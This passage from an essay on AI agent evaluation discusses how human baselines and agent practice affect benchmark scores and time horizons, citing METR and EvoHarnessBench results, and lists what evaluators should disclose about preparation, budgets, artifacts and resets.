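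The effect on a time horizon is just as large. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks like the missing-file error, its horizon is 81 minutes based on the contractor's time and 5 minutes based on the maintainer's. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a 16-fold difference, or four doublings, would move the date of "human parity" on such tasks by more than two years. The shift should be smaller for METR's main set of tasks, which it designed to require little background knowledge.

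The choice can also affect how fast progress appears to be. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing public software, the human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. METR had contractors try four tasks with estimates under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks with estimates of one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, as expected. The estimates are therefore much too low for newcomers on short tasks but about right on longer ones. This understates the horizons of weaker models, which can manage only short tasks, and so makes later progress look faster. METR thinks this may help explain why horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on its own tasks for models from 2024.

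Some of the contractors' extra time had causes other than unfamiliar code. METR watched recordings of people doing its standard tasks and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

METR's results suggest that an agent without practice is best compared with a newcomer. Its agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. All three models METR tested failed to add the comments properly in about 30 attempts, although the job took a maintainer five minutes. The agents and contractors had different difficulties, however, because the contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but struggled with the size of the codebase.

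*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recruiting people with expertise in the field and recording how long they take. This is sensible, but expertise is not enough, because METR's contractors were skilled engineers and still took many times as long as the maintainers. People in a baseline should also have about as much experience of the environment as the agent does. ARC Prize does this by using first-time players, and Epoch AI does so by letting people play its board game repeatedly. A company that wants to replace an experienced employee also needs the maintainer's time, however much the agent has practised, because it is choosing between the agent and that employee.

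### When preparation is the product

Equal practice can hide an advantage that customers would pay for. If a developer has spent a year training its agent on supplier audits, the agent is a better auditor, and a company that needs an audit on Monday has no reason to care how it became good. If the evaluator gives every rival enough practice to catch up, the ranking will no longer show what that year of work achieved. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which introduced a test based on experiments with animals, also points out that when developers design their own training, a test compares learning method and training together, so it can't show which learning method is better.

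Evaluators can answer this objection by publishing both scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend this themselves, because testing models as they arrive shows which is ready to use, while testing them after equal training shows which has the most potential.

The two scores can rank agents differently. Suppose agent A passes 60% of audits when it arrives and 68% once it knows the company, while agent B starts at 40% and reaches 75%. For simplicity, assume both learn from real work and improve all at once after 30 audits. By then A has passed 18 and B only 12. After that, B gains 7 passes on A in every 100 audits, so it catches up after about 86 more. A company should therefore choose A for 50 audits and B for 500, but it needs both scores to work this out.

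Evaluators who publish both scores still have to choose one to order a leaderboard by, and most readers will look only at the order. They should choose the score that fits the use they have in mind and print the other beside it. For dangerous capabilities, they should rank by the higher score, since an attacker can choose whether to let the agent practise.

### EvoHarnessBench's two modes

EvoHarnessBench already reports both kinds of score. It has 802 tasks, and the agent's harness grows in three to six stages. In *deployment* mode, Salesforce Research starts the system at every stage with nothing saved from earlier ones. In *self-evolving* mode, the system first practises on tasks separate from the scored ones. It may carry what it learns from stage to stage as memories, skills, instructions or changes to the harness's code, but the model's weights stay fixed.

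The table gives the results for single agents that received more and more tools. All of them used OpenAI's GPT-5. The business tasks come from a benchmark of company workflows, and the mixed tasks from one that covers many kinds of professional software.

| What the agent carries forward | Business tasks (454) | Tokens, millions | Mixed tasks (63) | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deployment mode) | 30.2% | 75.8 | 12.2% | 100.8 |
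| Full records of past attempts | 33.0% | 124.5 | 7.9% | 184.3 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 36.9% | 150.8 | 11.1% | 106.8 |
| Memories of tool use (MemToolAgent) | 38.6% | 148.0 | 10.1% | 83.8 |
| Improved instructions (GEPA) | 31.9% | 100.2 | 11.1% | 86.9 |
| Improved harness code (Meta-Harness) | 35.2% | 99.0 | 11.1% | 107.8 |

Every method of learning helped on the business tasks, but none helped on the mixed ones. Most of the losses on the mixed tasks amount to one or two tasks out of 63, so they could be chance. If Salesforce Research had published only the self-evolving scores, readers would have seen that MemToolAgent passed 38.6% of the business tasks, but not that practice accounted for only about 8 points of this, or that the same method did slightly worse than no practice on the mixed tasks.

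MemToolAgent used almost twice as many tokens on the business tasks as the agent that carried nothing forward, so a customer might have got some of the same improvement by letting the unpractised agent try again.

The time required also depended on which tools the agent could see during practice. When Salesforce Research showed MemToolAgent only the tools that each practice task needed, instead of the full catalogue, the time fell from 23.9 to 17.9 hours and the score stayed about the same (39.1%). Two evaluators could therefore both report allowing practice on the same tasks but give quite different times.

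### What a report should state

Readers can compare two scores only if they know how each agent or person prepared. The table lists what an evaluator should disclose, with an invented example from the pharmaceutical company and the mistake that each item prevents.

| What to state | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Level of access | The agent explored the shared drive and did 20 marked practice audits. It did not see the scored audits. | Taking recalled answers for skill |
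| Budget | Practice cost $50 for all copies of the agent together. Each scored audit cost up to $2. | Taking a bigger budget for a better agent |
| Stored artifacts | The agent kept 12 pages of notes and one search script, both published. Its weights did not change. | Overlooking answers saved in the notes |
| Resets | The evaluator rebuilt the drive before every scored audit and restored only the notes and the script. | Counting leftovers from earlier attempts as ability |
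| Scores with and without practice | The agent passed 41% without practice. After three separate practice periods it passed 58%, 63% and 68% of the same audits. | Crediting practice with what the agent could already do |
| Earlier training | The developer says that it trained the model on office tasks, but not how many. | Taking a head start for faster learning |
| Human comparison | Outside auditors passed 55% and the company's own auditors 80%. | Presenting parity with newcomers as parity with experienced staff |

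The example gives three scores after practice because results vary so much from one practice period to the next. Samuel and colleagues calculate their margins of uncertainty from these differences.

Publishing the artifacts lets other evaluators check them and test how much each one helped. If the notes contain a customer's private information, the evaluator can publish a description of the notes instead and let an independent reviewer read the originals.

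This costs more than publishing one score, mainly because the evaluator has to test the agent both with and without practice. An evaluator with little money can run the unpractised agent on a random sample of the tasks, as long as the report gives the practised agent's score on that same sample.

Earlier training is the hardest item to fill in, because the evaluator depends on what the developer will disclose. If the developer won't disclose the amount, the evaluator should report it as unknown, so that readers know a high initial score may be partly due to earlier practice.
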